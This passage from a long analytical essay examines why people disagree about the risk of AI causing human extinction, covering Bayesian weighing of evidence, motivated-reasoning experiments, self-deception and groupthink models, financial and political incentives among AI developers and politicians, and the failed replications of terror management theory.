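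Ben doesn't want to believe in the danger. He finds a flaw in the experiment, blames the break-in on careless staff and suspects the engineer of seeking attention, so he counts each item as only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. His odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 to 19, or about 15%. None of his judgements is absurd. After the first item, he would have been at 7% and Anna at 17%, and they might not have noticed the difference. They end up far apart because he discounts every item a little.

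Carla has no such wish, but she doubts the sources. She agrees that an honest source would have an 80% chance of reporting each of these things if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not, which gives Anna's ratio of four. However, she thinks there is a 50% chance that any source would raise the alarm whatever the facts, perhaps to sell a product or attract readers. For her, the probability of hearing each report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is not. Her ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, the same as Ben's, and she also ends up at 15%.

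Carla's calculation is sound if she has good reason for her distrust. Anyone with good reason to think that AI leaders' warnings of extinction are marketing should discount them. If Carla learned that all three reports came from one source, she should discount them further. That source is either honest in all three cases or alarmist in all three, so the reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5, and her estimate should rise only to 7%.

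Anna could be the one reasoning badly. If her three items were three articles about the same break-in, she counted one piece of evidence three times, and her estimate should be 17% instead of 77%. People who spend much of their time with others who worry about AI can easily make this mistake, because they hear about the same incidents repeatedly.

Someone who knew only that Ben and Carla both said 15% could not tell which of them was biased. Seeing how they treated good news would help. If an AI company announced that its new model had passed every safety test, Carla should doubt that too, while Ben might accept it at once. But treating good and bad news differently is not always a sign of bias. A company usually has more interest in calling its product safe than in calling it deadly, so a fair-minded person might trust its warnings more than its reassurances.

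### Whether the experiments show bias

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that two standard types of experiment cannot tell people like Ben from people like Carla. In an "outcome switching" experiment, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but half are told that it supported their political side and half that it opposed it. In a "party cues" experiment, everyone reads the same information, but half are told that it comes from a friendly source and half that it comes from a hostile one. If people judge the unwelcome version more harshly, researchers often conclude that political motives distorted their reasoning.

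Randomly assigned treatments change more than the motive. A conservative who reads that a study found benefits from gun control may dislike the result, but the result may also contradict much of what she has read. She may dislike agreeing with a hostile source, but she may also have found it unreliable in the past. To attribute a difference in reasoning to the motive, researchers have to assume that the treatment affected reasoning only through the motive, which statisticians call the excludability assumption.

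The solution aversion experiments may have a similar weakness. A Republican who reads a climate forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax could infer that someone on the left wrote both, and trust the forecast less. Other well-known studies start from people's existing opinions. Edwards and Smith (1996) built on the finding that people scrutinise arguments more closely when they conflict with their prior beliefs. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people argued against opposing points on gun control and affirmative action but uncritically accepted points on their own side. In both cases, people's wishes matched their prior beliefs.

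Experiments on political reasoning also have to infer what participants want to be true. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect beliefs about risk, doubts that many people define themselves by their ideology. It uses political outlook as a stand-in for the groups people have ties to. A person's party may therefore be a rough guide to what she wants to be true, but it may be just as good a guide to which newspapers she has read.

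#### Replies to the objection

Psychologists made a similar objection in the 1970s, and Kunda concedes that it applies to most experiments on how people evaluate research. Her main reply is her own 1987 study, in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but among men, consumption made no difference. The men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, so beliefs alone should have produced the same pattern in them. The pattern also disappeared among women when the article described the health risk as minor.

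This is better evidence than just comparing heavy and light consumers, but it depends on the men and women having had the same information. A woman who has drunk coffee for years without problems has some evidence about its effects on women that a man lacks, although one healthy person is weak evidence against a rare disease.

Michael Thaler dealt with prior beliefs more directly in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked Americans factual questions on politically charged topics and had them give answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that either always told the truth or always lied then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than theirs, and they had to judge which kind of source it was. By their own estimates, the two messages were equally likely to be true, so their prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust one more than the other. They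 still trusted messages that favoured their party more. People may not judge precisely which answer is equally likely to be too high or too low, but this is good evidence that political wishes affect judgement even when prior beliefs do not.

Another reply is that prior beliefs may also come from motivated reasoning. Carla's 50% distrust may come from years of learning about AI from critics she enjoyed reading. If so, her arithmetic today would be correct and her conclusion still biased. The same could be true of Anna's trust. A researcher would have to know how each of them came to trust or distrust those sources, which a half-hour experiment cannot show.

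### What a clean test on AI risk would require

A clean test would change what people want to be true about AI without changing what they know. Researchers could first ask participants how likely they think extinction is, how much they trust various sources, and how much certain findings would change their minds. They could then give half the participants a bonus tied to the share prices of AI companies, and the other half a bonus tied to an unrelated industry. Everyone would read the same mix of alarming and reassuring evidence. If those with a stake in AI gave the alarming evidence less weight than they had said they would, and the others did not, wishful thinking would be the likely cause.

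To test solution aversion, researchers could give all participants the same evidence but vary the remedy, with half reading about a government ban and half about private insurance. The researchers would need to tell everyone that a coin toss had chosen the remedy, so that participants would not treat it as a clue to the politics of whoever wrote the evidence.

Such a study would need about 400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, if participants' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points (16 × 25² ÷ 5² = 400). Researchers also could not reward people for correctly predicting extinction, because no one would be alive to be paid. They could instead pay for accurate forecasts of nearer events, such as the results of next year's safety tests.

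Nobody appears to have published a test like this on AI extinction. Hoes and Gilardi randomly varied what people read about AI, but not what those people hoped to find, so their study shows how information affects beliefs. A small bonus is a much weaker motive than a career or a fear for one's children, so a negative result would not rule out an effect among people with more at stake.

Almost everyone wants to stay alive, so researchers could not randomly assign that wish. The wish may lower everybody's estimate of the danger. But alarmed people want to survive as much as anyone else, so the wish cannot by itself explain why they are worried and others are not.

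## Incentives to play the danger down

People generally want to survive, but only some stand to gain salaries, shares or votes from continued AI development. This difference might help to explain why people disagree about the danger. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes the conflict of interest among AI developers as "unquestionable" and argues that any ethics panel would flag it. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check someone's judgement, but it doesn't show what they believe or whether they are wrong.

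### Self-deception and strategic speech

An executive who privately fears AI may strategically call it safe in public because admitting the danger could frighten investors, invite regulation or expose the company to lawsuits. Another may have convinced herself that AI is safe, and will say so even to her family. Legal protection for whistleblowers might persuade the first executive to speak openly, but it would not affect the second, who has no hidden fear to reveal.

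People's decisions about their own money can help to tell these cases apart. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes a study of mid-level managers who packaged American mortgages into securities before the crash of 2008. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell when prices fell. If they had secretly expected a crash, they would have stayed out of the market. They had probably deceived themselves, though they may just have been wrong, since people in the mortgage business hear mostly from others in it.

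This test doesn't work well for extinction. An executive's shares in an AI company would be worthless to her if she died, but so would anything else she owned, so keeping them doesn't show that she expects to survive. Anonymous surveys would be more useful, because someone who plays down the danger strategically can be honest in one, while someone who has deceived herself will give the same answer as in public. Jacob Coxon's claim that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic privately feared extinction suggests that some of the industry's public calm is strategic, but it is only one person's impression.

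### Workers who decide that their job is safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled self-deception in a 1982 article, *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. In the summary by FEE, an American free-market think tank, high wages attract workers to hazardous jobs. Thinking about the danger makes the workers uncomfortable, so they persuade themselves that the job is safe and don't buy safety equipment.

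In a simplified version of the trade-off, let p be the chance of an accident, k the price of equipment that prevents it, and L and F the costs to the worker, measured in money, of an accident and of living in fear. A worker who acknowledges the danger buys the equipment but still feels afraid, because putting it on every morning reminds her of what could happen. Her total cost is k + F. A worker who denies the danger feels no fear and buys nothing, so her expected cost is pL. Denial has the lower expected cost whenever pL < k + F.

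Suppose the worker has a 2% chance of an accident that would cost her $200,000, so her expected loss, pL, is $4,000, and the equipment costs $1,000. If she felt no fear, she would buy it and be $3,000 better off. If the fear is as bad for her as losing $5,000, facing the danger and buying the equipment is as bad as losing $6,000, which is more than pL, so she is better off in denial. If the fear is only as bad as losing $2,000, the total is $3,000 and she buys the equipment.

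A law requiring employers to supply the equipment would help the more frightened worker even if her employer deducted the $1,000 from her wages. She could go on believing the job was safe, and would pay $1,000 instead of an expected $4,000. Akerlof and Dickens used this kind of reasoning to explain why safety laws can benefit workers who would not have bought the equipment themselves.

Oddly, the model seems to require the worker to know how dangerous the job is in order to decide not to know. In practice, the process could be gradual. She might avoid the subject because it upsets her, and stop only if avoiding it began to have serious consequences for her.

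#### Evidence from real workplaces

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed economists to look for this kind of denial. In May 2020, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, surveyed American employees who were at home but had no choice about going back to work. The survey covered more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Those due back soon were more optimistic about the risk of infection at work than those due back later, but more pessimistic about the risk at home. A wish to feel better about going back would explain both differences. People about to return may have heard more about their employer's precautions, but that would not explain why they were more pessimistic about staying at home.

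Other evidence suggests that workers don't deny danger completely. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier finding that people in more dangerous industries thought their jobs were more dangerous, and that those who saw a risk earned extra pay for it. *Job Safety* (Viscusi) puts this extra pay at about $245 billion a year across the United States, in 2004 dollars. Workers who believed their jobs were safe would have no reason to ask for it. A roofer can know that roofing is more dangerous than office work and still underestimate the danger, so partial denial would be consistent with all of these findings.

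### When denial spreads through a group

Akerlof and Dickens's worker deceives herself alone, but people who build AI work in teams. In Bénabou's model, each member of a group decides whether to work on a shared project, and all receive the same news about whether it is sound. If the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop, or ignore it and carry on. People enjoy looking forward to a good future and dread a bad one, so ignoring the news makes them feel better but leads them to a worse decision.

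In Bénabou's model of a group project, each member's result depends partly on her own work and partly on her colleagues' work. He proves that one member's denial makes denial more attractive to the others if carrying on with a flawed project does harm. Colleagues who ignore the bad news then make everyone's future worse, which makes the truth more painful to face. If a flawed project still has some value, as when a bank makes ordinary loans in a mild recession, their optimism does some good, so the truth is easier to accept. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It does not require people to copy each other or to learn anything from each other's calm.

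Suppose θH is 10, θL is −20, and 90% of each member's result depends on the others. Working on the project lowers a member's payoff by 0.3, and each unit of gain or loss she expects gives her 0.15 units of pleasure or dread while she waits. The project had an 80% chance of being sound before any news arrived, but the news is bad.

If an employee's colleagues all stop, she can stop too and lose nothing. If she ignored the news, she would expect 10 units and enjoy 1.5 units of hope (0.15 × 10). But she would lose 0.3 units by working and do herself 2 units of damage (10% of 20). This total loss of 2.3 exceeds the 1.5 she would gain, so she accepts the news.

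If her colleagues all carry on, she will lose 18 because of them whatever she does (90% of 20), and accepting this brings 2.7 units of dread (0.15 × 18). Ignoring the news spares her that dread and gives her a little hope, though less than before. A person who knows that she always ignores bad news can't fully trust her own optimism, so she falls back on the original 80%. She then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which gives her 0.6 units of hope (0.15 × 4). The benefit of denial is now 3.3 (2.7 + 0.6) and the loss from it is still 2.3, so she ignores the news too.

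The same people could therefore settle into either realism or denial, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. Bénabou shows that some groups can go either way like this whenever

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL),

where q is the original chance that the project is sound. The right-hand side is the harm that each member suffers from the others' denial. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 30 = 6 and the right-hand side is 0.9 × 20 = 18. People must also care about hope and dread to the right degree, which with these numbers means between about 0.10 and 0.23 units for each unit of gain or loss.

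Managers affect their staff more than their staff affect them, so in a hierarchy the staff tend to adopt the managers' realism or denial. Bénabou expects denial to be worst in groups whose members can't easily leave and which work on new, complex technologies that usually make money but have a small chance of ending in disaster. AI companies seem to fit this description well. But when he wrote, nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official investigations of organisations such as NASA and Enron.

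### An AI engineer with shares

An engineer owns $3 million of shares in the AI company where she works, and reads a persuasive argument that its products could one day kill everyone. If she believes it, she will feel afraid at work every day. Akerlof and Dickens would expect her to be tempted to decide it is wrong. She can't buy safety equipment against this danger, but she could protest about a risky project or refuse to work on it.

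A factory worker who ignores a hazard may get hurt as a result. The engineer would die in an AI catastrophe too, but her own choices have very little effect on whether she dies. If a protest by her would lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion, and she values her own life at $10 million, the added safety is worth one cent to her (10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.01). She therefore loses almost nothing by denying the danger if she thinks only of herself. If she values everyone's life as much as her own, the same protest saves eight lives on average and is worth $80 million, so denying the danger would be a terrible mistake.

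Hazard pay can compensate a factory worker for the risk of a broken leg, but the engineer's shares can't compensate her for extinction, because she would not be alive to spend the money. The shares also add little to her wish for AI to be safe, since she already wants to live. But they give her a reason to stay at the company, and so a reason to think that staying is right. She can think that without believing that AI is safe, since she might believe that her company is more careful than its rivals, or that somebody else would build the same thing if she left. Financial interests may therefore lead people to make excuses for building AI more than they lead people to give low estimates of the danger.

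Bénabou's model fits her better in one way, because her colleagues' decisions affect her much more than her own do. She could probably find another job, but leaving would not let her escape the danger. But nobody else can escape it either. A nurse who owns no shares is just as exposed to what AI companies do, so the model seems to predict denial among nurses too. Yet most of the American public says it is concerned.

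Bénabou also assumes that the project looked worthwhile before the bad news arrived. With an 80% chance of success, that requires the harm from failure to be less than four times the benefit of success, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Few people would say this of everyone's death, even if they expect AI to cure most diseases. The assumption is easier to accept for someone who initially put the chance of disaster at 1%, because the harm could then be up to 99 times the benefit.

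### Why builders continue

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI ask why people would build something that is going to kill them. One possible answer is that each engineer expects the disaster to happen with or without her and would rather be rich in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is partly right, but that people who like cynical explanations exaggerate its importance. Elon Musk described similar reasoning in June 2025, when he said he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

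Yudkowsky and Soares give more weight to ordinary human failings. Inventors have often harmed themselves with things they believed were safe, as Thomas Midgley did with leaded petrol. People also get used to danger. For more than two decades from the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients died from anaesthesia. Anaesthetists seem to have accepted these deaths as unavoidable, which can explain, without greed, the delay in adopting the simple monitoring standards that later cut the death rate about a hundredfold.

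They see the same habit in AI, where researchers casually swap their estimates of the chance of doom. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over 50 years, so even his lower figure is at least 10,000 times what they would accept. The comparison fairly shows how far AI is from a mature branch of engineering, but it is less fair as a criticism of Amodei's choice. An unsafe bridge usually doesn't get built if the engineer refuses, whereas Amodei would expect a rival to build advanced AI if he refused.

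Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives who talk about the end of the world have never really pictured it. They borrow the phrase "missing mood" from the economist Bryan Caplan to describe people who predict a catastrophe without grief or horror. Meindertsma similarly believed in the danger for seven years without fearing it. Executives have good reasons to stay composed in public, though, so it is risky to infer their feelings from interviews.

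Their most useful suggestion is that people who fully understood the danger didn't start AI companies, which left the field to those who had convinced themselves that things would be fine. This selection effect doesn't require self-deception. Suppose 100 people consider founding an AI company in 2015, and the 50 most worried decide against it. The founders will be less worried than average even if money affects nobody's judgement. The same process would make the staff of MIRI more worried than average, so we can't use it to tell which group is right.

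Yudkowsky and Soares spoke to many of the founders before the companies existed, which gives them better evidence than most critics have, but they still present much of their account as guesswork. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics blog at the University of Texas, agrees that psychological factors drive developers "recklessly forward", and adds the sunk cost effect and fear of missing out. But it declines to judge whether AI would kill everyone. Without that judgement it is hard to call the developers reckless, since a small enough danger would justify their confidence.

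#### Critch's list

Critch's *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* lists biases that could affect a team deciding whether to release a powerful system. The illusion of control could keep the developers from noticing that nobody would be able to stop it. If they did notice, they might still wrongly conclude that it was safe. People tend to like things more the more often they see them, an effect that a review of 208 experiments found to be robust, and developers see their own system every day for months. They may also be reluctant to abandon a design after years of work on it, and Critch cites evidence that software teams are especially prone to this.

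He also cites optimism bias. A system that killed everyone would kill the people who released it too, but they might think it could hurt other people but not them.

Most of these biases could affect an unpaid volunteer as easily as an engineer with shares, so they are a separate explanation from financial interest, and changing people's pay would not remove them. Critch's evidence comes from other fields and does not measure how AI developers judge their own systems.

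### Voters, rivals and lobbyists

Politicians rarely own large stakes in AI companies, but they need votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. On average, they did not reward it for preparedness, such as flood protection, although a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

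Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for this. People receive relief money directly, and journalists report on it. The benefits of preparedness may come only after the president has left office, and voters can't see how bad a flood would have been without it. These last two problems would be severe for AI. If a safety law passed in 2027 prevented a takeover in 2035, nobody would know, but the companies it slowed down would remember their losses. If a president did nothing and AI then caused human extinction, no voters would be left to hold the president responsible.

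The study measured votes, not politicians' beliefs, so it is better evidence of why they might neglect a danger than why they might feel calm about it. AI may also be easier to campaign on than flood protection. Few voters notice the budget for training firefighters, but a law against superintelligent AI would be front-page news, and most Americans already tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet independent safety standards.

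#### Rivalry with China

Politicians who fear AI may also fear that China will build it first. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the White House titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. The polls of September 2026 suggest that many voters think similarly.

A senator might think that the risk of extinction is 10% if the United States and China race to develop AI, 9% if only the United States slows down, and 2% if both do. Slowing down alone would reduce the risk by one percentage point and give China the lead, so she might reasonably vote against it. A treaty to slow down together would reduce the risk by eight points, so she has a strong reason to seek one. But her estimates give her no reason to tell voters that the danger is small. If she does tell them that, she may be saying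 it only to win support for the race, or she may have come to believe it because it makes the race easier to defend.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that fear of China really motivates AI researchers. They point out that researchers did not give this reason when OpenAI began, and argue that anyone who thought both a Chinese victory and an AI catastrophe would be terrible would at least bring up a treaty. The first point is weak, because Chinese companies were much less of a threat in 2015 and a newer reason can still be sincere. The second is stronger, although a person might not mention a treaty because she thought it hopeless.

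#### Lobbying

Technology companies also pay people to influence politicians. In 2025 some of the largest lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict regulation, started that August with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Lobbying can lead politicians to hide their concern about AI extinction or to feel less of it. A candidate who believes in the danger may keep quiet because she fears an expensive campaign against her. A politician with no technical staff may sincerely accept a lobbyist's assurance that the danger is science fiction, particularly if nobody else has visited her office to explain it. Outsiders would see the same silence or reassuring speech in both cases.

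The companies' lobbying can fail badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The senators' objections were mostly about children, artists and the rights of states, so we can't infer much from the vote about their views on extinction. The White House accord of September 2026 suited the industry better because it was voluntary. Lobbying may be why it was voluntary, though Trump already disliked regulation.

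### Leaders who warn and employees who leave

The size of a person's financial stake in AI is evidently a poor guide to what they will say about its danger. Several heads of the largest AI companies have warned loudly about it, while Mark Zuckerberg, who also has an enormous stake, has been much less worried. Some critics think the warnings are good for business, but in that case the companies would have an incentive to raise alarm as well as to play the danger down.

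Employees with a lot to lose, including Coxon and Evan Hubinger, have also spoken out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take the shares. Such cases show that money doesn't always silence or reassure people, but not how often it does, because employees who have persuaded themselves that all is well have no reason to resign or call a journalist.

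Incentives may instead have led Musk and Amodei to deceive themselves about something else, such as whether they can make AI safe or whether anyone could stop it. But if calm and alarmed executives both count as evidence of self-interest, nothing an executive says could count against the theory that interests shape beliefs. A better test would survey the same employees anonymously for several years. If the theory is right, their estimates of the danger should fall after they receive shares and rise after they sell them or leave the company, compared with the estimates of colleagues who read the same research.

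The same test should apply to people whose careers depend on the danger being real. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records six speakers who blamed complacency and denial for holding back AI safety, and one who attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. Alarmed people also have more obvious interests. Donors fund MIRI because they fear AI, and Yudkowsky has worked on the problem for more than 20 years. He changed his mind about AI once, but he had much less to lose then.

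## Terror management theory and how well it has held up

Salaries, shares and votes give only some people a reason to play down the danger of AI, but everybody knows they will die. According to terror management theory, people keep their fear of death in check by defending their worldview and their self-esteem. PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation draw on this theory to explain why warnings about AI extinction fail to move people. The theory looked well supported in 2010, when a review combined 277 experiments, but researchers have since had great difficulty reproducing its central result.

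### From Becker's book to a theory

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that humans want to stay alive, as other animals do, but also know that they will die. He thought nobody could bear to have this constantly in mind, so people deny it by trying to become part of something that will outlast them. They learn how to do this from their culture. A soldier can die for his country, a scientist can make a discovery, and a believer can expect to go to heaven. Becker drew mainly on psychoanalysis and did no experiments.

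In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned these ideas into terror management theory. A worldview, in their sense, is a set of shared beliefs about what the world is like and how a good person behaves. It may promise literal immortality, such as an afterlife, or symbolic immortality through a family or nation that lives on. Self-esteem is a person's sense of living up to that worldview. Together, they keep the fear of death manageable. In *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), the three founders and a colleague add close relationships as a third protection, because friends and partners make people feel secure and reassure them that their beliefs are right.

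If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, they should defend it more strongly after a reminder of death, which psychologists call mortality salience. They should be harsher on someone who insults their country or breaks its moral rules, and kinder to someone who praises it.

The theory's supporters distinguish this defence from a more immediate one. While people are consciously thinking about death, they try to get rid of the thought. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives the examples of turning off a news report about the death toll and telling oneself that one isn't in a high-risk group. *The influence of mortality reminders on cultural in‐group versus out‐group takeaway food* also lists reducing one's real vulnerability among the immediate defences. Worldview defence comes later, when the thought has left a person's attention but is still active in the background,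 and it need not have any logical connection with the danger. For example, someone who has been thinking about cancer may become angrier at people who burn flags.

### A standard experiment

In a typical experiment, American students first fill out personality questionnaires. The researchers then ask some of them to describe the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses in them, and to write down what they think will happen to them as they physically die. A control group answers the same questions about something else, often dental pain. Dental pain is unpleasant but not deadly, so if only the death group reacts, the researchers can rule out unpleasantness as the cause.

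The student is then given a distracting task. She might fill in a questionnaire about her mood, or read a short neutral passage and guess whether a man or a woman wrote it. Terror management researchers think this delay is essential. They expect her to suppress thoughts of death at first, but suppression takes effort and should wear off after about two to six minutes. The thoughts should then return without her noticing, and she should begin to defend her worldview.

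Finally, she reads an essay criticising the United States, supposedly by a recent immigrant, and answers questions about it, such as how much she likes the author. If students who wrote about death give the author lower ratings on average than those who wrote about dental pain, the researchers count the difference as worldview defence.

### The judges' bail study and the 2010 review

Abram Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues published the first experiments on the theory in 1989. In the most famous one, 22 municipal court judges in Arizona set bail for a hypothetical woman accused of prostitution. Those who had first answered the two questions about death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. Rosenblatt and colleagues concluded that prostitution violated the judges' moral beliefs, and that thinking about death had made them defend those beliefs. In a follow-up with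 students, only those who disapproved of prostitution reacted this way.

The judges' result is striking because courts expect judges to ignore this kind of influence, but the sample was tiny. In a group of 11, one judge setting bail at $1,000 instead of $50 would raise the average by about $86. It would take nearly five such judges to produce the whole $405 difference, but the true effect could still have been far smaller.

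By 2010, Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher had combined the results of 277 experiments, which *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* says came from 164 studies. They found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and the predicted reaction, equivalent to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between people who were reminded and the control group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person reminded of death reacted more strongly than about 77% of the control group. The effect was slightly larger among Americans and students.

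Bias in the individual studies carries over into such a review. The average experiment had 87 participants. With two equal groups, the difference between them has to reach about 0.43 standard deviations to be statistically significant (2 × √(4 ÷ 87) ≈ 0.43). If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and journals publish only significant results, every published experiment of this size that supports the theory will show an effect at least twice as large as the true one. Averaging hundreds of them will not correct the exaggeration.

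*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent review by Simon Schindler and colleagues, which put the average effect at 0.34 standard deviations, less than half of Burke's figure. After accounting for publication bias and researchers' freedom to choose among analyses, Schindler and colleagues no longer found a robust effect on worldview defence, the theory's best-known prediction. The reported effects had also shrunk slightly over the years.

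### The failed replications

Many Labs 4, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2022, was an attempt by 17 laboratories to repeat a classic terror management experiment from 1994. It had 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories followed a procedure that the theory's originators had helped to design, and others worked without their advice. In both groups of laboratories, people who had written about death did not defend the United States more strongly than people who had not.

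Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied that Klein and colleagues had departed from the plan they registered in advance, and so might have missed a real effect. The complaint is fair, because registering a plan is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. However, an effect of 0.75 standard deviations would be obvious in a sample of that size under almost any reasonable analysis. If Chatard and colleagues are right, the effect they are defending is still much weaker than the one in Burke's review.

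Treger and colleagues ran five studies to build on the theory rather than test it, asking, for example, whether the need to belong explains why people defend their worldview. They planned to reproduce the standard effect first, but never did. The table shows participants' average ratings of the anti-American essay's author, with higher numbers being more favourable. The theory predicts lower ratings in the death group.

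| Study | Participants | After writing about death | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | 3.55 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 103 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 230 | 4.14 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 178 | 3.97 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 183, of whom 90 read this essay | 4.88 | 5.18 |

Only the difference in Study 3 was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. When Treger and colleagues pooled the 651 ratings from these comparisons, the overall effect was close to zero.

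The first two studies also repeated the bail question, with online participants instead of judges. In Study 1, participants who had written about death set bail at $383 on average, and the others set it at $328. In Study 2, those who had written about death set the lower average, $244 compared with $321. Neither difference was significant, and both were much smaller than the $405 difference found in 1989.

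Each study was large enough to detect an effect the size of the one Burke and colleagues reported, but none could reliably detect Schindler's effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The usual 80% chance of detecting an effect that size requires about 140 people per group (16 ÷ 0.34² ≈ 138), and no study had more than 110 people writing about death. The pooled analysis had a much better chance of detecting it, but also found no effect.

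Most participants in the first four studies came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do short tasks. They earned 35 cents in each of the first two studies, and the researchers could not control how long they spent on the distraction task. They may have finished it too quickly for worldview defence to begin. This explanation doesn't work for Study 5, in which nearly two-thirds of the participants were students in a laboratory.

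Perhaps the essay no longer threatens anything people care about. Treger and colleagues point out that patriotism has declined among young Americans, and that an essay attacking the American dream might not offend someone who had stopped believing in it. Participants' average agreement with American values was only 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 7. But if this were the reason, the most patriotic participants should still have reacted as predicted, and on the whole they didn't. A few analyses of people with particular levels of self-esteem or religiosity did fit the theory, but with so many analyses, some were bound to fit by chance, and these patterns disappeared in other studies.

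Treger and colleagues do not reject the theory. They suggest that writing about death may never have been very frightening except to young American students, or that it has become less frightening as people talk about death more openly. These possibilities matter much more for the theory's history than for AI, because an effect that existed in 1989 but has since faded can't explain why people today are calm about extinction.

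### When people think about death

The replications described so far measured worldview defence, the last step in the theory. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier step, whether and when writing about death makes thoughts of death come to mind more easily. Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries repeated a 2012 experiment by David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes. About 3,400 students remained after exclusions for reasons such as already knowing the theory or rushing through the study.

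The students wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Half then read a news article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions on it before doing a word puzzle, while the rest went straight to the puzzle. In one version, students filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could become words about death. A student who completed "coff" as "coffin" rather than "coffee" was presumably more likely to have death in mind. In the other version, students made five words out of a set of letters.

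Writing about death brought it to mind, but only a little. Students who wrote about death completed, on average, 0.17 more death-related words than those who wrote about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six students. In the version with loose letters, the difference was 0.06 words.

The delay reduced this effect. Among students who had written about death, those who read the hotel article completed on average 0.20 fewer death-related words than those who went straight to the puzzle, and made 0.11 fewer from the loose letters. The results varied a lot between laboratories. Trafimow and Hughes had also found that a delay made thoughts of death less accessible, though their effect was considerably larger.

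#### Why the timing is a problem

Terror management researchers had predicted the opposite. They expected people to suppress thoughts of death at first and to have those thoughts return later, so students who did the puzzle immediately would find fewer words about death than students who waited. Rife and colleagues saw the pattern expected for an ordinary subject. A student who has just written about dental pain will think of "tooth" more readily than usual, and the effect will have begun to fade by the time she has read about a hotel.

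This leaves the standard experiment without a good explanation for its delay. Researchers added the delay so that they could measure worldview defence once thoughts of death had returned in force, but this evidence suggests they were measuring it while those thoughts faded. The result also casts some doubt on the argument by Greenberg and colleagues that death affects people differently from other subjects because everyone has a strong motive not to think about it. Rife and colleagues recommend comparing reminders of death directly with reminders of other things. If people respond to both in the same way, death may not be as unique as the theory requires.

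#### Possible replies

Defenders of the theory can point to a 2015 review by Christopher Steinman and John Updegraff, which found that longer delays made thoughts of death more accessible. But the studies they reviewed may have the same publication bias as the rest of the field, whereas Rife and colleagues registered their plan in advance and reported results from every laboratory that stayed in the project.

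Another possibility is that the hotel article was too short. Earlier researchers had concluded that people take longer to start defending their worldview after an intense reminder of death, such as writing about their own death, than after a subtle one. If the article was too short, students who spent longer on it should have found more words about death. Rife and colleagues found no consistent sign of this, though few students are likely to have spent very long on the article.

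The pandemic may also have distorted the results. Rife and colleagues collected their data over about a year from spring 2020, when the news was full of deaths. They think this would have made the effects larger than usual. It could instead have made them smaller, because the students who wrote about dental pain would have had death in mind too. But it is hard to see why the pandemic would make thoughts of death fade during a delay if they normally grow stronger.

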